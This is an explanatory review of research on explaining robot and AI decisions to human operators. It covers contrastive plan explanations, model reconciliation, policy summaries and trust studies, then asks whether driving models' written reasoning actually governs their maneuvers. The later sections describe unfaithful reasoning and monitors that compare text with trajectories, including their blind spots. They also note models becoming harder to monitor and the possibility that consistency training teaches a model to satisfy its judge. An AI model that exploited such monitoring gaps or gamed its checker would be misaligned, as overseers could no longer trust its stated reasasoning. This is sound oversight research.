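Fox, Long and Magazzeni argued in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that people who ask "Why did you do that?" often mean "Why didn't you do what I would have done?" They proposed having the planner try the person's alternative and compare the two plans, which is called a contrastive explanation. This approach is still popular, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026).

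In the example, the operator asks why the robot didn't take the direct corridor. The software reruns the planner with the corridor as a requirement and displays both plans. Suppose the robot can call a porter, who needs 6 minutes to come and unlock the door. The new plan takes 6 + 2 = 8 minutes, compared with 5 for the detour. The call to the porter also shows the operator that the corridor door is locked, which is why the robot took the detour.

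If no porter is on duty, the planner finds no plan that uses the corridor, and the operator learns much less. Fox and colleagues note that planners are not very good at proving that no plan exists, and that it is extremely hard to turn such a proof into a short argument a person can follow.

The planner may also meet the requirement in a useless way, for example by sending the robot one meter into the corridor and then back out to take the detour anyway. Engineers can prevent the robot from returning to the point where the person stepped in, but it may still rejoin the original route a few steps later.

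Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested whether people ask contrastive questions in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Fifteen people watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. About 90% of all questions contrasted part of the plan with an alternative. The most common type of question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a particular action at all. These participants knew the planning problems well. By contrast, in an earlier study of people assessing an AI player in the video game StarCraft, more than 70% of questions were "what" questions, apparently because much of the game was hidden from them.

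The researchers then had software generate 840 contrastive questions about standard planning problems. The median extra planning time was under 4 seconds. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was 3 minutes for most problems. In those cases, an operator can't tell whether the alternative plan is impossible or just hard to find.

Some of the alternatives were better than the original plans. In the best case, which involved moving and stacking crates, a randomly generated question led to a plan about a third shorter. Planners for problems this complex rarely guarantee the best plan, and an added requirement can lead the search to a better one. So asking "why not B?" can improve a plan even if the person asking has no special insight.

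The test on people was much weaker. Twenty volunteers imagined that they worked in a warehouse and questioned its robots' plan until they were satisfied. All of them could see the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences highlighted in color. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without it. The comparison therefore tested the display rather than contrastive explanation itself, and no volunteer had to find a mistake in a plan.

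The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes research for Australia's defense science agency. People who used a planning system to allocate resources performed better, and trusted the system more, when it explained its decisions. But the account gives no figures and does not report results separately for good and bad advice from the system.

In principle, a contrastive explanation could help an operator catch an error. Suppose someone has unlocked the door but the robot's map shows it as locked. The comparison will still favor the detour, but an operator who knows the door is unlocked could see that the alternative plan includes an unnecessary call to the porter, and correct the map. The operator argument depends on people noticing this kind of mismatch, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

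Fox and colleagues also describe an explanation for use while a plan is being carried out. The software lists the facts the plan depends on, such as that one point on the map connects to the next, and sends an alert if one of them changes. If a passage on the detour were blocked, the alert would name it, but the operator would not be alerted to changes elsewhere in the hospital. This could spare the operator from working out whether an unexpected change affects the plan.

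### Correcting the operator's beliefs

After a contrastive explanation, the operator still has to infer which of their beliefs was wrong. Model reconciliation, a method from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, identifies that belief for them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as the smallest change to a person's beliefs that makes the robot's plan look best to them.

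Let M_R be the robot's planning model and M_H the operator's version of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π under model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when:

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

For the delivery robot, the cost of the detour equals the minimum of 5 minutes on the robot's map but exceeds the minimum of 2 on the operator's. The software looks for the smallest set of changes to M_H, all of them consistent with M_R, that gives a model M′ in which:

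C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Suppose the robot's map shows that the corridor door is locked, the elevator works and the upstairs hallway is blocked. The operator believes that the door is open, the elevator is broken and the hallway is clear. The software corrects one of these beliefs at a time and replans after each correction. If it corrects the belief about the elevator or the hallway, the direct corridor is still the fastest route, at 2 minutes. If it corrects the belief about the door, the detour becomes the fastest, so the explanation is only that the door is locked.

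A minimal explanation can become invalid when the person learns something new. Suppose that going upstairs would take a robot 4 minutes if the elevator worked and the hallway were clear. While explaining another trip, the robot tells the operator that the elevator works. Because nobody has mentioned that the hallway is blocked, the operator now has reason to think that the robot should have gone upstairs on the earlier trip. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever the person learns afterward.

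One example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves. A person who doesn't know this may skip the tucking as a waste of time, and the robot may topple over. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. It doesn't mention the torso because the robot lowers it automatically as it tucks.

The method assumes that the software has an accurate model of the operator's beliefs, which is rarely true in practice, and that the operator can find the best plan as well as the planner can. A more serious problem for reliability is that every change moves the operator's beliefs toward the robot's model. If someone has unlocked the door and the robot's map is wrong, the software will produce the same explanation, and an operator who accepts it will replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a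 person to respond by correcting the robot, but the algorithm does not check for cases where the person is right.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and had a map that might be out of date. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for each right answer, lost 20 for each wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation.

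Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, and the robot's map was always right. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable route, but every route was workable. The experiment therefore shows that people can understand these explanations, but not that they can use them to stop a bad plan. Even when the route was already the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, which suggests that they found it hard to plan as well as the software.

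A robot can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the operator expects, but this may be less efficient. In the same study, the routes that looked best on the participants' maps scored an average of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes (lower is better). Explaining the robot's routes took an average of 2.5 corrections to the map.

### Summaries of learned policies

Many robots learn how to act by trial and error instead of searching through a written model. They learn a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy may be a neural network, with no list of conditions for people to question. Because the robot's choice of action hardly matters in most situations, a policy summary shows an operator only the moments when it matters most, instead of hours of behavior.

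HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Dan and Ofra Amir, selects these moments using the policy's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the algorithm defines the importance of a situation as the best action's value minus the worst's:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

It runs the robot in simulation, keeps clips of the most important situations and replaces the least important clip whenever it finds a more important one. A later version also avoids clips that closely resemble each other.

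Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a slightly different measure in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state critical if the best action's value exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a set threshold. The table applies both measures to invented values for the delivery robot.

| Situation | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
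|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Person crossing some way ahead | −20 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 9.3 |
| Person stepping out right in front | −20 | −20 | 8 | 28 | 18.7 |

Both measures exclude the empty corridor. HIGHLIGHTS gives the other two situations the same importance, whereas Huang and colleagues' measure ranks the last one higher because only one action is safe in it.

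A clip can score high without being informative. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, in which the situations scored as most important had the character right next to the food. Eating the food was much better than turning away, but nobody would need guidance to see that.

The larger weakness is that the values are the policy's own estimates. For example, a robot that has never learned that glass doors are solid will estimate that driving on toward one is about as good as stopping. The situation will therefore get a low score and never appear in the summary, and the operator will have to notice that it is missing.

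People seem to learn from these clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original HIGHLIGHTS study, in which participants watched clips of three Pac-Man players that had trained for different lengths of time. They judged the players' relative skill more accurately than people who saw other kinds of summary. This would help someone choose a robot, but not decide when to step in.

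Huang and colleagues asked 72 people whether, in each of six situations, they would take control from a program playing the video game Pong. One group knew only that the program won 95% of its games. The others saw a set of critical states. The researchers had put each set together by hand so that it contained at most one flaw.

When the set showed the program making a wrong move, people trusted it much less and were more willing to take over. When the set lacked a situation that should have been critical, their trust ratings did not fall significantly, and they were only slightly more willing to take over, a difference that could be due to chance. The set therefore did little to alert people to gaps. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set still wanted to take over in situations like the ones the program had just handled correctly.

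Better teaching might help people predict what a robot will do. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that had to decide when driving through mud was worth it. Everyone watched demonstrations and then practiced predicting the robot's route. Some also had to explain their predictions, and others had to find and correct the mistake in a wrong route. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted new routes, either right away or a day later, when 30 participants returned. With about 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. In the first test, people did much worse on the robot whose costs and rewards were more finely balanced. Operators would probably most need to predict the behavior of this kind of robot.

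### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

The best evidence that explanations help people catch a robot's errors comes from *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), which varied both the robot's ability and its explanations. Online participants searched a simulated town with a scouting robot in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it killed the participant's character and restarted the search.

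One version of the robot was always right, while another occasionally declared a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen. Each participant worked with one robot throughout. Some received only the robot's verdict, some also received its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and others received a report of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table shows the averages for the 140 people in the analysis.

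| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor report | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
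| Always right | Sensor report | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased correct decisions and completed missions. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. If that rate held across all the decisions, the table implies that people without explanations rejected about 43% of the wrong verdicts and accepted about 78% of the right ones. These shares were about 72% and 96% with confidence figures, and about 66% and 91% with sensor reports. The estimates are rough because participants who died repeated buildings, but they are consistent with the explanations helping people tell wrong verdicts from right ones. People did better than the faulty robot would have done alone when they had explanations, and worse when they didn't.

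The explanations worked because they contained evidence about which verdicts were wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile conversation, which lowered the robot's confidence and appeared in the sensor report. Participants also found out whether each verdict was right as soon as they entered the building, so they could learn, for example, to ignore any verdict with a confidence below 75%. If all of a robot's sensors failed together, its explanations would not warn the operator. Many operators also wait much longer to learn whether they were right.

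For the robot that was always right, every override was a mistake. People who saw its confidence overrode it in about 12% of decisions, compared with about 7% for those who saw only its verdict. This may be chance, since none of the differences for this robot was statistically significant. But when a robot is always right, telling people it is unsure can only make their decisions worse.

Among people who saw confidence figures, average trust was 6.15 for the faulty robot and 6.18 for the perfect one, so trust ratings alone would have made the robots look equally reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot because its explanations made it more useful, which would be reasonable. But people who saw only the confidence figure also reported understanding how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain that. They had no way of knowing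 that the camera was broken, so they could work around the fault but not report it for repair.

*A Tale of Two Explanations* (Edmonds et al., 2019) reports another gap between trust and performance, in a robot that learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. Live displays of the robot's internal state increased people's trust more than a written summary did. But the parts of the system whose displays increased trust most were not necessarily the parts that contributed most to opening the bottles. A designer who chose displays by how much people trusted them could therefore leave out the information that matters most when the robot fails.

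### Explanations and attention

Explanations can also change how much operators check. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied a NASA planner that recommends where to land aircraft that can't reach their destinations. Twelve commercial pilots at a simulated ground station worked through six scenarios, each with six aircraft to divert under time pressure. In some scenarios they saw only the recommended runway. In others they also saw the estimated chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and in a third set they saw the reasons for that estimate as well.

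The pilots' trust was highest when they saw the reasons for a recommendation. They checked the weather report or approach chart behind it 62–65% of the time when they saw only the recommended runway, and 28–44% of the time when they saw more. Adding the reasons to the percentage made almost no further difference to how often they checked.

Checking less was harmless here because the planner always recommended the best available runway by its own calculation of risk. The study therefore can't show whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation, though people who check less have fewer chances to catch one. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency also made pilots agree with the planner more, but they found no significant effect on agreement when they tested for it.

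The pilots did use the percentage sensibly. When the risk shown was low, they looked at other airports about 38% of the time, compared with 74% when they saw no percentage. When the risk shown was high, they did so 76–78% of the time, about as often as without the percentage. They checked less only when checking was less likely to matter, which works well as long as the percentage is accurate.

A study of a real robot also found that explanation let people pay less attention to the robot. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (2020), 60 people played the computer game Snake while a small robot drove across a large map beside them. They had to press a button whenever it entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half of them also learned that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares.

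The explanation did not affect how quickly people reported the robot's errors or raise their trust ratings. On the first two maps, people who received it tended to play Snake better than those who did not, but the difference disappeared by the third. The explanation may have let them watch an unfamiliar robot less closely without missing its mistakes. But both groups spotted errors so quickly and accurately that an explanation could hardly have helped them do better. Each run lasted about a minute, and it was easy to see when the robot entered the wrong square.

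### Diagnosing a robot that has stopped

When a robot stops in the middle of a task, people can see that it has failed, but they may not be able to see why. A robot standing motionless at a table may be unable to see the milk carton, separate it from the background or reach it, and each problem needs a different remedy. The case for explaining decisions to operators is based on their knowing something that the system doesn't. Here the missing information is mostly in the robot's software, but the person can move the carton.

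Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation should include. People without training in robotics watched a simulated Fetch robot fail to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. One group got no explanation. The others got one of four versions, which for a hidden object were roughly as follows:

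- The robot could not find the object.
- The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view.
- The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object.
- The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because it is hidden from view.

Explanations that gave both the cause of the failure and the last step that succeeded helped people most in finding the cause and the remedy. Stating which action had failed was not enough. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), also found that people were better at choosing remedies when told the cause than when given no explanation or told only which action had failed.

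This is good evidence that explanations can help people repair failures, although participants only chose remedies and did not carry them out. The result is not so surprising, because someone who learns that an object is hidden has almost learned what to do about it. The researchers also included only failures that an untrained person could be expected to understand, which would rule out a broken motor.

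The researchers wrote the first set of explanations themselves, knowing what had gone wrong in each simulation. A working robot has to diagnose its own failure, so Das and colleagues trained a neural network to translate the robot's recorded state into a sentence that gave the cause and the last successful step. In a second experiment, set in an office the network had not been trained on, the network's sentences helped people as much as the researchers' own. That is encouraging, but a simulation gives cleaner information than a real robot's sensors. A wrong diagnosis could be worse than none if it led someone to move the carton closer when the problem was a box in front of it.

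Language models can describe a much wider range of failures. REFLECT, a system that Liu, Bahety and Song introduced in 2023, condenses a robot's sensor records, including images and sound, into a written summary of what happened. A language model uses the summary to explain the failure, and a planner uses the explanation to correct the robot's plan. In the researchers' tests, the explanations helped the robot recover. No operator has to read them, so the results don't show whether explanations help people supervise robots.

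Replanning also tests the explanation. If REFLECT attributes a failed grasp to a closed cupboard and the robot succeeds after opening it, the explanation was probably right. But a second attempt at grasping a slippery cup may succeed even if the explanation was wrong, so engineers can compare how often the robot recovers using the explanation with how often it recovers by simply trying again. An operator who only reads the explanation cannot test it this way, and a language model can write a convincing account of a failure it has misdiagnosed. The reasoning that vision-language-action models write while driving has the same problem.

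## Whether a driving model's written reasoning governs its maneuvers

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs both language and physical actions. In a car, it writes a short account of what the car should do and why, and produces a trajectory. One sentence from Alpamayo-R1, a driving model made by NVIDIA, reads "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." If the car then slows down, the sentence may have caused it to, or the model may have reacted directly to the brake lights in the camera images and would have slowed whatever it had written. An engineer can use the sentence to trace a fault only if the sentence influenced the maneuver.

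### From camera images to a sentence and a trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving system that converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that language models process. A vision-language model then writes the reasoning one token at a time, followed by tokens that represent a trajectory. A separate decoder turns these into 64 waypoints, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. The decoder can use the images as well as the text, so information about a braking car can reach it through the written reasoning or from the images.

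Driving models connect their written reasoning to their maneuvers in different ways. AutoVLA writes a chain of reasoning and then, in the same sequence, picks its movements from a fixed list of action tokens. ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, then condenses the result into a single planning token, which its planner uses instead of the text. OmniDrive's trajectory planner doesn't receive the reasoning. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. The object list in a modular driving stack mostly avoids this weakness because the planner has to use the list.

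NVIDIA claims that the reasoning improves the driving as well as explaining it. Compared with a version that outputs only trajectories, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, made the model's text and actions 37% more consistent with each other. The Alpamayo-R1 weights that outside researchers tested had not been trained this way, but the weights of its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, had.

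### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the model's performance and faithful if it reflects the process that actually selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so better driving doesn't show that the written reasoning explains how the model drives.

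Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two NVIDIA researchers, found further evidence in *Lost in Fog* that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is functional. They ran the model on the same scenes with and without its written reasoning, by allowing it either 512 tokens or just one. Its waypoints were on average 2.06 m from the car's actual path with the reasoning and 2.33 m without it. But the longer version also gave the model more computation, and the researchers did not test meaningless text of the same length. The gain may therefore have little to do with what the sentences mean.

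To test for faithfulness, a researcher can overwrite the text and watch the trajectory. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right", the planned path should turn right. Foutter and colleagues define the ideal case formally. For reasoning that consists of a single step, their condition reduces to:

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here a is the trajectory, o is the set of camera images, and do(z = z′) means that the researcher has replaced the model's text z with z′. The equation holds if the images affect the trajectory only through the text. Ordinary sentences are too imprecise to meet this condition strictly, since "turn right" doesn't give the position of the curb. Practical tests require only that a change in meaning move the trajectory in the matching direction, and by more than a change in wording does.

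### Editing the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this kind of test on four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited it, fed it back and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. They used five edits:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
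- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision so that it was wrong, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left"
- negating the decision with a fixed template

A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

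D is the average distance between matching waypoints on two trajectories. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the camera images. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision shifted the waypoints by 0.639 m more than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras shifted them by 3.28 m. The extra shift from the rewrite was therefore about 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras (0.639 ÷ 3.28). The table gives the corresponding percentage for each edit. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded drives, from which the researchers used 799 and 349 scenes, respectively.

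| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text that contained the wrong decision. Both models seem to depend on having something in that position, but its meaning has little influence on where the car goes. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text made almost no difference, while all three changes to its meaning had a clear effect.

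Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behavior are weakly coupled. That conclusion is fair for AutoVLA and ORION but less obvious for Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, and few driving decisions call for one as large. The rewrite that scored 19% moved the end of the planned path by about 2.1 m, more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift is sideways. The scale works well for comparing edits to the same model, but it can't show how strong the coupling ought to be.

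### Left, right and the shape of the road

Manalu and colleagues also tested, without altering the text, whether the models' trajectories matched their written reasoning. They took the scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right and checked which side its trajectory ended on. On DriveLM, AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

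Of the models compared, AutoVLA's text best predicts its direction, but the model hardly responds when that text is changed. This is probably because its text and trajectory both follow from the same images and navigation instruction, so they agree without one causing the other. An engineer who only compared the text with the trajectory would probably judge AutoVLA's reasoning faithful.

The result for Alpamayo is harder to interpret because the test used the path's endpoint and apparently made no allowance for bends in the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and relative to the lane's center the car moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, as the text described. A curve can easily hide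 a nudge this small, whereas AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 m apart. Some of Alpamayo's 84 apparent contradictions may therefore be correct maneuvers on curved roads.

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had given as its reason, erased it from the camera images, and reran the model. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that the reasoning depends on what the cameras see. The trajectory did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

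### Conflicting results for Alpamayo

Other studies reach very different conclusions about the same family of models. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning text strongly affects how Alpamayo 1.5 drives. They drove it along an empty street in the CARLA simulator and inserted text about a car or a pedestrian in the way. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, it had traveled 20.1 m less than with its own reasoning, a difference of about a third of the route. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened its planned path slightly.

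They then put real obstacles on the road and inserted text saying that the way was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, so text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak.

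ORION's trajectories also changed with its text, but not because of what the text meant. The researchers tested two altered versions of a passage that had made ORION plan to cover less distance.

| Text given to ORION | Steps at which the planned path got shorter | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
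| The word "depicts" repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

Yet ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its actions in 74–100% of cases, often more closely than Alpamayo's did. This match can be misleading, as it can with AutoVLA's left and right turns.

Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of Alpamayo's response to the text as an upper bound. NVIDIA trained the model on real camera footage, so CARLA's computer graphics probably make its vision less reliable and increase its reliance on the text. On a suburban route, the model kept writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts. When given text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

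In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts calling for incompatible maneuvers, and the trajectory stayed the same. Strong visual evidence in the scene can't fully explain this, because the trajectory stayed the same even when the researchers blocked some of the model's inputs. They tested only one scene, though, so their result carries little weight against Manalu and colleagues' findings from hundreds.

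Most of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can answer questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. A general-purpose model of the type it was built on scored 70.6%. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1). Alpamayo's low score is a reason to doubt what it writes about causes, but it doesn't show whether Alpamayo acts on what it writes, because a model can misunderstand a scene and still follow its written reasoning.

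Priyadershi and Frtunikj changed the images instead of the text. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's outputs with those for the clean images. The trajectory moved by 4.1 m on average when the text stayed the same and by 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much, when any word changed. These distances look much larger than those of Manalu and colleagues because they combine all 64 waypoints into one figure, the square root of the summed squared distances. If every waypoint moved equally, 21.8 m would mean that each moved by 21.8 ÷ √64, or about 2.7 m.

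The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Fog that hides the car in front can change the sentence and the trajectory separately, so the result doesn't show that the text governs the maneuver. A change in the text might still serve as a warning signal, but their version compares each text with the one for a clean image, which a car in fog doesn't have. The text alone didn't reveal the problem, since the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were corrupted.

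*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) adds evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning has some effect on its maneuvers. The paper's method predicts, while the model is still writing, whether the finished reasoning will be correct, and steers the model toward correct reasoning. In simulation, this improved trajectories and safety scores on a set of difficult scenes. But when the researchers corrected a robot-arm model's mistaken statement about whether it had grasped an object, the arm's movements barely changed.

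Together, these results suggest that the text partly influences Alpamayo 1.5's maneuvers, mainly when the images leave the decision open. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a model that acts on its reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it, whereas mistakes in ORION's reasoning do no harm because the text does not affect its maneuvers. Faithful text is more useful to an engineer, but a model that follows its text can crash if it hallucinates a clear road.

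### Checking the trajectory against the text

Reasoning text may be useful even if it doesn't govern the maneuver. If a model writes "stop" but plans to drive on, at least one of the two outputs is probably wrong, and software can check for such conflicts before the car carries out the plan.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a driving model's written reasoning governs its maneuvers, using 150 hand-labeled pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They first checked whether each text was reliable enough to serve as a standard, which required it to be true to the scene, propose a safe maneuver and give reasons that supported that maneuver. Fifty of the 150 texts failed, 43 of them because they described something the images didn't support. Texts about keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

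For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched their texts (3%). These numbers are small, and one person did most of the labeling. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, 10 did not match their texts.

The researchers then built software monitors to find the inconsistencies. The simplest uses fixed rules to match phrases in the text to movements. The others use an AI model as a judge to compare the text with the planned waypoints. The best version also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane, which prevents it from mistaking a bend for a turn. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of inconsistencies found, and a perfect score is 1.

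| Monitor | Inconsistent pairs flagged (of 26) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 74) | F1 | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| Waypoints only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 |
| With lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 |
| With lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 |
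| With lane position, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 |

The best monitor is good at detecting inconsistencies, but 18 of its 25 alarms concerned safe trajectories. A more accurate judge would hardly reduce these false alarms, because most inconsistencies are harmless. Even a monitor that always agreed with the human labels would flag 19 safe trajectories along with the seven unsafe ones. A car that checked ten plans a second and flagged a fifth of the safe ones would raise about two false alarms every second. The rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, since the researchers picked their scenes for variety. With a smaller judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that correctly identified an inconsistency from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of inconsistencies found from 88% to 60%.

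Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second and DeepSeek's model typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, took about 0.1 seconds but gave the most false alarms of the three judges. Yu and colleagues did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

A larger gap is that people had already removed the 50 unreliable texts, so the monitors never saw them. Those texts accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set of 150. When a model wrongly writes that the road is clear and then drives accordingly, its text and trajectory agree, so a monitor has no conflict to find. The monitor may therefore become less useful as models become more faithful, because the more closely a trajectory follows the text, the less often an error in the text will show up as a disagreement. Checking for such errors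 requires comparing the text with the scene.

Monitors of this kind also depend on models continuing to write down their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Training for faithful reasoning

Developers could also try to make the text more faithful during training. Ordinary training may not do this. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's outputs before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and found that trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

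They therefore trained a separate model, which they call Pinocchio, to check another driving model's output for consistency. That driving model describes the scene, justifies a move, names the maneuver and then gives a trajectory. Pinocchio checks whether the description fits the image, whether each later step fits the one before it, and whether the trajectory also fits the justification. During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward was essentially:

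reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ λ log c

Here c is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a given pair of steps is consistent, λ is the weight of that check, and the sum covers all five checks. Training used about 100,000 American driving scenes, and the table shows results on about 20,000 German scenes. The error is the average distance from the path a human driver took.

| Training | Trajectory error | Outputs that passed every check |
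|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Then rewarding accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Then rewarding reasoning that matched an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Then rewarding accuracy and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training for consistency made the text agree with the trajectory much more often, but the driving was about 4% less accurate than with a reward for accuracy alone. Another AI model, Gemini, judged whether outputs passed and had also supplied the labels from which Pinocchio learned, so the new model may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini would pass. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks without using the text to compute its trajectory. The gain is therefore in consistency, which is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it.

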